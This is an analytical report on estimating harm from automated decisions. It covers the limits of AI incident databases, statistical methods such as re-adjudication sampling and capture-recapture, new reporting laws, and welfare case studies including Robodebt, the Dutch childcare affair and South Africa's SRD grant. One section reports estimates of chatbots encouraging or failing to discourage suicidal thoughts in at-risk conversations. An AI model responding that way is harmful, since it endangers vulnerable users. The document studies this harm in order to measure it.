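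The sample is good evidence that both software errors and failed supervision cause harm. It can't show which arrangement is safer, because that would require knowing how many decisions each one handled.

### Are autonomous systems causing fewer incidents?

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the number of reported incidents attributed to fully autonomous systems has fallen every year since 2022, and the large majority of all reported incidents involve systems under human control.

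This is weak evidence that unsupervised software has become safer. The autonomy label is part of an assessment of national security threats, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and was not designed to record whether anyone reviewed a decision. A scam in which someone uses a video generator to imitate a celebrity would naturally be labeled "human-controlled", even though the scammer's control of the software doesn't protect anyone.

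Late entries could also change the trend. Google's earthquake alert system, which sent alerts without human approval, failed to warn people about the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. The AI Incident Database added this incident only in mid-2026, so any earlier count for 2023 would have missed it. The database also dates the incident to 3 February, three days before the earthquakes.

The rise of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) creates a further difficulty. Before 2023, the systems cited most often included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Booth reports that incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered those three combined. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

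This pushes down the share of every other kind of incident, even those becoming more common. Suppose a database records 60 wrongful automated decisions among 120 incidents in one year, and 90 among 360 a few years later. The number has risen by half, while the share has fallen from 50% to 25%. The MIT project also found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Either more reliable systems or more deepfakes could explain that. Dilution cannot explain the fall in incidents attributed to autonomous systems, because their number fell, but a shift in what journalists cover might.

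The Kosovo search added to this imbalance because all the incidents it found involved synthetic images or videos. Only 13 of the 148 new entries from May to July 2026 were in Atherton's groups for automated institutional decisions and for economic, employment and pricing harms.

### The OECD's autonomy labels

The OECD monitor's labels look better suited to the question because they use the terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop". But only eight of the 20 September entries had a label, and several of those labels were doubtful.

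The software labelled a story about Iowa's share of a legal settlement with Meta "human-out-of-the-loop". Although Meta's systems choose posts without a person approving each one, the complaint was that the platforms had addictive features, which people at the company had designed. Two stories about drones in the war in Ukraine got the same label, although the monitor's summaries do not mention whether an operator was watching or could call off an attack.

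A Delhi court case over deepfake videos was labeled "human-in-the-loop", presumably because a person had made the videos. Three other deepfake stories had no autonomy label. Using these labels to compare supervised with unsupervised decisions would mistake a scammer's involvement for human oversight.

News articles rarely describe who reviewed a decision, how long the reviewer had, or whether the reviewer could change it. A better language model would not be able to extract these details from articles that omit them.

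### Why none of these figures is a rate

The databases record harms but not how often the systems are used. They may include one wrongly stopped benefit payment, but not the thousands of payments that the same software handled correctly. The 89 AI failures in Hoffmann's sample make up 44.5% of the incidents examined, but this doesn't mean that an AI system has a 44.5% chance of failing.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use causes harm more often, or because people are more likely to report the harm. They propose a way to separate these factors, but it needs data from outside the databases.

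An incident must pass six stages before it appears in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report, and the case has to fit their definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each stage passed it, only 1 in 64 would be recorded.

Incident databases are probably especially likely to miss wrong decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, because a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it was wrong. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

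The definitions also exclude some cases. The OECD counts a system as AI only if it infers how to produce its outputs, and the monitor starts with news that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts. Harm from fixed rules, such as an income limit, may therefore never qualify.

### What the new reporting laws will reveal

Mandatory reports could reduce the dependence on journalists, but existing laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act, which has the widest reach, requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and public benefits. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must file separate reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

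The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. On that timetable, the reports might not show any trend in welfare or recruitment errors for several more years, and even then the reports might not be public.

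California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). Both laws apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require the reports to be public.

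Neither state law would have required a report about Arkansas's home-care cuts or Discord's bans. A state agency that buys a simple scoring tool is not a frontier developer, and wrongly stopping 60 people's benefits does not legally count as a catastrophe. Even the EU's reports would show only how many serious incidents occurred, not how many decisions the systems made.

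## How can the scale of harm be estimated when most of it goes unreported?

Incident databases can only give a minimum count of harms. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that all the world's reporting amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities" of people experiencing AI harms. Estimating the rest requires information that news stories lack, such as a random sample of decisions or the total number the software made. Every method is biased, but most err in a predictable direction, so even a crude estimate can be useful.

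### Counting successful appeals

Suppose an agency's software denies 1,000,000 claims in a year. Claimants appeal 1% of the denials and win 80% of those appeals. If the tribunal was right each time, at least 8,000 denials were wrong. If the 990,000 people who did not appeal had equally good cases, 800,000 denials would have been wrong in total.

The appeal records are consistent with an even wider range, because every unappealed denial could have been wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies bounds of this kind, taken from the economist Charles Manski, to incident data. The bounds widen as the share of unreported cases grows. Here 99% of the denials are unexamined, so the bounds run from 8,000 to 998,000 and are almost useless.

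The number of successful appeals nearly always understates the number of wrong decisions. The share of appeals that succeed usually overstates the error rate, though it was probably too low in Arkansas, where the formula's faults stayed hidden.

### Deciding a random sample again

The agency could narrow the range by picking 400 of the unappealed denials at random and having experienced staff decide them again. Suppose they find that 60, or 15%, were wrong. The same rate across all 990,000 unappealed denials would mean 148,500 were wrong. Adding the 8,000 from the appeals gives about 157,000 wrongful denials.

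A different sample of 400 files might have contained 50 wrong denials, or 70. This uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error, the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400, which is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 11.5% to 18.5%, so the total is probably between 122,000 and 191,000.

| Assumption about the 990,000 unappealed denials | Wrong denials in total |
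|---|---|
| None was wrong | 8,000 |
| 15% were wrong, as in the sample | About 157,000 |
| 80% were wrong, as in the appeals | 800,000 |
| All were wrong | 998,000 |

On these figures, the appeals exposed only about one wrong denial in twenty. A sample of 400 files would give nearly the same precision even if the agency had denied ten million claims, but halving the width of the range would take about 1,600 files.

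The calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they misjudged 5% of the correct decisions and 5% of the wrong ones, they would report an error rate of about 18.5% instead of 15%. The distortion is much worse when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 1%, the same reviewers would report about 6%, because most of the errors they reported would be their own mistakes. The estimate can also be too low, because even careful reviewers will repeat the software's mistake when the fact it lacked is also missing from the file.

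American unemployment insurance has a permanent audit programme. Under Department of Labor rules, states draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims for investigators to check. As O'Rourke explains in *Workers Denied* (2025), investigators of denied claims conduct new interviews and collect new data to supplement the file. Each year they examine at least 150 denials per state in each of three categories. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper. In 2023, 11.26% of denials for too few earnings or hours were improper, or about 161,000 of an estimated 1.43 million.

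The error rate the programme reports also depends heavily on how an error is defined. In California, 97.45% of these denials contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper. Most of the errors were procedural, such as mishandling the check of a worker's more recent wages, and would not have changed the outcome. The 25.58% figure is based on just 134 cases, so it has a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

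Investigators check only the reason the state gave for refusing the claim. Someone wrongly refused for low earnings might still have been ineligible for another reason, so the error rate somewhat overstates how many people should have received money. It also leaves out everyone who gave up before the state made a decision. O'Rourke's figures group denials by legal ground and don't separate those made by software from those made by a person, so they can't show how many of the errors came from automation.

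The same method works on private companies if someone can compel them to hand over files. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, examined private insurers that provide Medicare, the public health cover mainly for older people. It sampled refusals by 15 large insurers to approve treatment in advance, all issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 eligible cases against Medicare's rules, and doctors reviewed those that depended on medical need.

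In the watchdog's review, 13% of the denied requests met the rules. The watchdog reviewed a smaller share of denials from the biggest insurers to spare them work, so it weighted the results. Each file from the two insurers with the most denials represented about 104 denials, and each file from the nine with the fewest represented about 21. The resulting estimate was 1,631 wrong denials that week, or 84,812 a year if every week was the same.

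An earlier report by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The two figures cover different years, and the 75% includes refusals to pay for treatment already given, but a gap this large is strong evidence that appealed cases are not typical. The 13% may be somewhat low, because the insurers supplied the records and the reviewers could not check whether anything was missing. However, some of the denials counted in the 13% might have been permissible, because the government's guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria.

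Re-adjudication need not stop at a sample, and Michigan later re-examined thousands of its automated fraud findings.

### Multiplying exposure by an error rate

If nobody can obtain the files, researchers can multiply the number of decisions by an error rate measured elsewhere. The number of people exposed to automated decisions is often easier to find. TechTonic Justice's 2024 report *Inescapable AI*, by Kevin De Liban, estimates that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States. The report defines low-income as below twice the federal poverty line.

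| Area | Low-income people exposed |
|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million |
| SNAP food assistance | 42 million |
| Rental housing | 39.8 million |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million |
| Child welfare | At least 72,000 |

Many people appear in several rows, so adding them up would count the same person more than once.

The 92 million figure counts people exposed to the systems, whether or not they were harmed. It includes people whose Medicaid applications the software correctly approves, who may well be better off for the speed. TechTonic Justice also uses a broad definition of AI, and its figure for Social Security disability benefits includes planned uses as well as current ones. The estimate is an upper limit on how many people the systems could have harmed, and it is useful for showing how many people a shared fault might reach.

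Estimating harm from the number of people exposed to automated decisions requires an error rate, and small differences in that rate matter. If each of the 73 million people in Medicaid faced one automated decision a year, hypothetical error rates of 0.5% and 5% would mean 365,000 and 3.65 million wrong decisions. Real rates could come from tests with known answers or from logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that run the systems, because public incident databases don't show how many decisions the systems made in total.

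Whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on where the error rate comes from. A rate from a supplier's test on tidy data will probably make the total too low, since real files have missing pages and misspelt names. Applying the share of denials that were wrong to all decisions will make the total much too high. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 5% of requests for advance approval in 2018. If 13% of those denials were wrong, about 0.65% of all requests were wrongly denied, and applying the 13% to every request would overstate the harm twentyfold.

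### Asking the people affected

Surveys can reach people who never appealed, sued or spoke to a journalist. They can also show what share of victims complain, which lets researchers estimate the total number of victims from the number of complaints.

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate the total number of victims of investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media, and about 62,000 in 2025. Older surveys found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Multiplying the number of complaints by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

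The multiplier is probably too large. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and covered consumer fraud in general, whereas the average loss in the 2024 complaints was about $138,000. People who lose that much are surely more likely to complain than people cheated over a diet pill. If 10% of them complained, the 2024 total would be 420,000. The researchers also cannot tell how many of the scams used deepfakes, and they do not rely on these totals.

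Surveys about automated decisions miss some harm because many respondents do not know that software was involved. They can also overstate harm when it is rare. Suppose a faulty benefits system has hurt 0.1% of adults, and a survey of 2,000 adults includes two of them. If 1% of the others mistakenly say they were hurt, the survey will include about 20 false reports and overstate the harm elevenfold. Surveying only people whose benefits had stopped would reduce this error, because a much larger share of them would have suffered the harm.

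### Comparing two incomplete lists

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of the same kind of harm to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose a legal charity has a list of 120 people whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped, and a newspaper has a list of 80. Sixteen people are on both, so the charity's list includes 20% of the newspaper's cases. If it also includes 20% of all cases, the total is 120 ÷ 0.2, or 600. The general formula is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 120 × 80 ÷ 16 = 600. The two lists together contain 184 different people, so an estimated 416 are on neither.

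This works only if being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. A claimant who is articulate, angry and lives near the newspaper's office may well contact both. Such claimants make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If being on one list doubles a person's odds of being on the other, the number of people on neither list doubles to 832 and the total rises to 1,016. Lists that cover different regions overlap too little, which makes the estimate too large.

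*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how much dependence between lists can matter, in a case unrelated to AI. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two official lists and estimated that police killed 7,427 people over eight years, including 2,103 who were on neither list. But in 26 states, officials had used only public media to identify deaths for one of the lists, and a killing that made the news was probably more likely to be on the other list too.

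Researchers cannot estimate how strongly two lists depend on each other from those lists alone. Lum and Ball therefore used estimates from studies of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had at least three lists. Most pairs of those lists overlapped more than chance would predict. Correcting for a similar dependence raised the American total to about 10,000, so the two lists had missed roughly half of the killings. The correction assumes that American record-keeping resembles record-keeping in those conflicts, which is debatable, but it is hard to dispute that ignoring the dependence makes the estimated total too low.

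The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would have the same problem, since both rely mainly on news. Their duplicates and vague entries would also make it hard to tell when two records describe the same case. If a researcher missed four of the 16 matches in the benefits example, the estimate would rise from 600 to 800.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, combined three databases to study harm to children. The combined set has 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, which is right for a count, but a two-list estimate would require the number of duplicates. They present their results only as counts of reported incidents.

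### Using records from courts and inquiries

Courts and inquiries can compel an organisation to release records that no researcher could obtain. In Arkansas, litigation led to the finding that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of home-care beneficiaries. That is roughly 1,500 of about 8,000 people, far more than the few who sued.

Court records can be excellent evidence about the system in dispute but a poor guide to other systems. People are more likely to sue when the harm is severe and a lawyer is available, so applying a notorious system's error rate to a whole sector would probably overstate the harm. Counting only the harm in cases that reached court would understate the total.

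A list of court cases may reveal little about how many people have been wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches. Mengesha and colleagues cite 10 cases documented by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, up to the end of 2024. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police do most of this work and nobody systematically counts their searches. The true number of wrongful arrests is therefore at least 10 and could be many times higher.

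### Following the trend when the total is unknown

Underreporting distorts a trend less than a total if the share of harms recorded stays constant. If a database records 5% of harms each year and its count rises from 50 to 75, harm has risen by half, even if nobody knows the share is 5%. But if the share rose to 7.5%, the count would rise from 50 to 75 with no change in harm.

Mengesha and colleagues build on this with a framework that borrows from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads in populations. The framework is meant to show whether harm is growing faster or more slowly than exposure. An analyst first writes a four-part monitoring question, which the researchers abbreviate to SORT. Their main example is chatbots, which usually reply without anyone reviewing the answer.

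| Part | Meaning | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

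The wording matters because a question about conversations has a different answer from one about deaths. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best available tier of evidence:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
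- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The conclusion gets the confidence level of the weaker estimate, so excellent data on harm cannot make up for guesswork about exposure. The two trends then place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
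| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Concentrating" means that fewer people are exposed but each faces a greater risk. "Mitigating" can be misleading because it also covers an agency that lowers its error rate but causes more total harm by checking many more people.

### The chatbot estimate, step by step

For the chatbot question, the researchers first looked for a minimum in the AI Incident Database. A language model judged whether each entry matched the question and gave a lower and an upper figure for the number of harms it covered. Of the 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, and three were general stories. The program added up the figures to get a lower total of 10,014 and an upper total of 110,025. Almost all of each total came from two of the general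 stories, one on OpenAI's user figures and the other on chatbot characters that appeared to promote harm.

For the trend, the researchers used a Tier 2 estimate from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, which they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly, assuming a rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

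| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The researchers assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many random combinations. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

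The fall in harm per exposure depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users largely cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. But their simulation varies harm and exposure independently, so its percentages are only a rough guide. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, where bad responses are probably more common than usual, so the 4 million may be too high. A bad response also does not necessarily injure anyone. The direction of the trend is plausible if OpenAI's models improved as much as its tests indicate and other companies' models improved too, but the totals are much less reliable.

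### Correcting for delay and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a related model that tries to correct the incident counts. Reports can arrive months after an event, so counts for the latest months are too low. If only 60% of a month's incidents are usually on record after three months, an analyst can divide the count at that point by 0.6 to estimate the final count. The model also uses Google search trends to separate a rise in harm from a rise in public attention. That adjustment could remove part of a real increase, because people also search more when serious harm increases.

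Companies' own figures have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of accounts a company bans partly reflects its spending on detection. A company that doubled its team of investigators might ban more accounts even if misuse stayed the same, and one that dismissed the team would appear to have no misuse.

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to show even whether a harm is growing. Mengesha and colleagues judge the trend in wrongful arrests unclassifiable, although recorded cases rose between 2022 and 2024 and more police forces appear to be using the technology. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, also rules out using its counts to estimate how common such failures are, partly because people seldom report cases where safeguards worked. Declining to give an estimate can still be useful if it identifies what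 data is missing. For the arrests, that is the number of searches state and local police run and the number that lead to an arrest.

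## How much harm have automated decisions done in welfare and tax?

Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa have used automated checks that wrongly took or withheld benefits from very large numbers of people. Courts and official inquiries later obtained many of the records, so the figures are better than almost any in the incident databases. These are among the worst known cases, so their error rates are a poor guide to welfare in general. The Dutch system relied on a trained model, while the other two compared numbers using fixed rules.

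### Australia: Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, the welfare department took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a longer period and compared the result with what people had reported. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes this method, known as income averaging.

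Averaging a year's income gives the right fortnightly figure for someone with a steady wage. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

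| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Correct benefit over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,525 |

Averaging irregular income does not always produce a false debt. Someone who claims all year and earns A$300 and A$700 in alternate fortnights should receive A$525 and then A$325 in benefits, or A$850 in total. Averaging gives A$425 each fortnight, which adds up to the same total. It fails when income goes outside the range in which the benefit tapers, or when the person claims for only part of the year, as Mia did. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that it was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

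When the department found a mismatch, it first told the recipient to explain the difference. If the explanation was missing or inadequate, it decided that the person owed the money, and it could then deduct the debt from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Often the recipient was the first person to check the calculation properly. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old.

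Beach finds that the government claimed A$1.763 billion or more in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts had no proper legal basis, but some of the 433,000 had probably been overpaid something, since people do misreport their income. The totals therefore don't show how many people, like Mia, owed nothing.

The scheme's fault was known years before the government acted on it. Critics were attacking the scheme publicly by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. Tribunals had repeatedly refused to accept averaging as proof of a debt, and the government had received legal advice that it was unlawful. The government kept the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it cut existing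 debts of that kind to zero.

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and said it had left people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the latest settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

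A first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The victims' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission produced new evidence, and added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026). They will receive an average of about A$3,500 each after the company that funded the lawsuit takes A$35 million from the compensation.

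The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This almost exactly equals the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of the cost appears to be money the government had no right to demand.

### The Netherlands: the childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based partly on parents' own estimates, and looks for errors later. From 2013 to 2019 it used a model to decide whom to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One risk indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

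The officials who handled flagged families could see that an application was high-risk, but not why. They couldn't judge whether the suspicion made sense, or tell the parent which document would clear it up, because they didn't know whether the software had reacted to a missing contract, a low income or a foreign passport.

The tax authority's reading of the law, not a high score itself, made families repay ruinous sums. The authority held that a parent who had failed to pay even a small part of their own share of the childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year. A family that received €8,000 and paid €400 of its €500 share could owe the full €8,000. Dutch courts accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used, so families could lose their money without the model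 being used.

The National Ombudsman criticised one of these group investigations in 2017. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the issue, and a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). The 43,753 include parents harmed by any part of the affair, not only those the model wrongly flagged.

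The count of victims may also be too low. The recovery agency gave each applicant a quick first check and then offered a fuller assessment, in which staff looked at more records and heard the parent's own account. About 14,740 of the recognised victims had failed the first check. Another 5,286 applicants failed it and declined the fuller assessment. They may have had weaker cases than those who carried on, but some of them were probably victims.

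Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Because 61% of these parents got only the minimum, the awards are a poor measure of what each family lost. Some families may have received more than they lost. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) responds to press reports of possible overcompensation. Other families lost much more than the award covers and can claim further damages separately.

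The basic awards total about €1.8 billion, while the budget for the recovery operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The operation also covers debts, further damages, support for families, and payments to children and former partners. Its scope may still grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a ruling published on 25 November 2026 in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

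### South Africa: the Social Relief of Distress grant

In both earlier cases the government mostly tried to recover money it had already paid, but in South Africa the main harm was a refusal to pay at all. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, gives adults with almost no income R370 a month, or about US$23.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes two automated checks on grant applicants. The first searches government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for the applicant's name. The second obtains the total deposited in the applicant's account that month from their bank. If the deposits exceed R624, the applicant doesn't get the grant.

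The bank check counts every deposit as income. If a neighbour without a bank account has R700 in wages paid into the applicant's account, the applicant appears to earn too much for the grant. The databases may identify the type of income correctly but be out of date, so a person who lost a job a year ago can still appear as employed. When the two checks disagree, the bank check overrides the databases.

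Twala found that the bank check was fully automated and that the social security agency did not verify why an applicant's name appeared in a database. Refused applicants could appeal to a tribunal, but only online, and they could not submit evidence that was not in their original application. The online form had no place for extra documents, such as a letter proving that the applicant had lost their job. During the case, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

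Nobody knows how many people the checks wrongly refused. These are the main figures in the judgment:

| Figure | People | Why it is not a count of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated to qualify | 18.3 million | Some never applied |
| Applied in March 2023 | 14 million | Some did not qualify |
| Approved in March 2023 | 8.3 million | Some may not have qualified |
| Estimated wrong refusals, from a 2021 report | 4.5 million of 13 million eligible | Inferred from the age of the data, not from re-examined cases |

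The estimate in the last row comes from researchers at the University of Cape Town. Officials told them that the unemployment data was more than one to two years old. They combined this with how often South Africans move in and out of work, and inferred that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people. The method is reasonable for estimating an order of magnitude, but only reassessing a random sample of refusals could confirm the figure.

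Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the updated digital process. But the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 in the same month, and applications nearly halved, so some of the fall would have happened even if officials had decided every application.

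Again, the faults were already known, and the agency's own reports had called the bank check a "blunt instrument". A court examined the system only after a 2023 lawsuit, which included sworn statements from people the system had excluded. In January 2025 Judge Twala ruled that the automated checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence were unlawful, and ordered the government to raise both the grant and the income limit over time.

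The government appealed, telling the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The court heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people now receive the grant. The organisations had asked the court to change the rules for the future, not to order back payments, so people refused in 2022 may get nothing even if the organisations finally win.

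### Wrong fraud flags in Britain and the United States

Lesser-known systems also flag many innocent people. Britain's welfare department uses an algorithm to pick housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it marked as high-risk were incorrect. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports official figures showing that the share was 34% to 37% in the three years to 2023, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims were correct.

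The US tax agency uses filters to hold back refunds on suspicious tax returns. In 2018, its internal watchdog, the National Taxpayer Advocate, reported to Congress that year's false positive rates: 63% for filters aimed at identity theft and 81% for those aimed at other refund fraud. The agency may have improved the filters since.

A system can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. If 5% of all claims contain an error, reviewing a list in which a third do will find errors at nearly seven times the rate of reviewing claims at random. The harm to the claimant depends on what happens before someone looks at the flag. A British claimant faced a review, which is a nuisance and can be frightening. An American taxpayer went without the refund until the agency had finished checking, and the refund can be a large part of a low-income family's money for the year.

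### What automation gets right

The South African grant is also one of the better arguments for automation. Twala records as undisputed that the government set it up quickly in May 2020 and that more than 16 million poor people benefited in its early stages. Paying that many people through welfare offices would have taken much longer, and the queues would have been dangerous in the first months of the pandemic.

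The government also reasonably argued that, with millions of applications a month, only automatic checks could keep out fraud and mistaken payments. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but objected to ones that excluded people who qualified. Automated approvals raise far fewer problems than refusals, because someone the software wrongly approves loses nothing unless the state later demands the money back.

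In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driving permits. It found that automation had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check the results. Uniformity does harm when the rule is wrong, as Robodebt showed.

People working through files by hand are also slow and make mistakes. The Dutch recovery operation is among the most careful that governments run, with a personal caseworker for each parent. By the end of 2025, parents and others had filed 19,903 objections, with about 8,700 still pending. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part. People who object are not typical, so the 37% is not an error rate, but this record hardly justifies returning every benefit decision to a caseworker.

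### Would a reviewer have prevented the harm?

A reviewer can correct factual mistakes in a case, but a reviewer who has to follow an unlawful rule will reach the same decision as the automated system, only more slowly. All three national cases involved both factual mistakes and unlawful rules.

| Country | Rule a reviewer would also have applied | Error a reviewer could have caught |
|---|---|---|
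| Australia | An average can prove a debt | The recipient's payslips contradict the average |
| Netherlands | A small shortfall forfeits the whole year's benefit | The parent did pay, but a document is missing |
| South Africa | Every deposit counts as income | The database lists a job that the applicant has lost |

South Africa is the only one of the three with even rough figures for each. The 4.5 million wrong refusals in the 2021 estimate came from old data, which a clerk could have corrected by looking at a letter of dismissal. For the rule, the judgment cites the government's warning that excluding gifts and loans from "income" would add up to R60 billion a year to the grant's cost. Elsewhere it gives R60 billion as the new total, which is more plausible. At R4,440 a person per year, that total would pay for about 13.5 million people, whereas the 2024–25 budget covered about 8 million.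 The rule might therefore have excluded more than 5 million people whom a diligent clerk would also have had to refuse. Twala called the government's costing highly speculative. The two groups also surely overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

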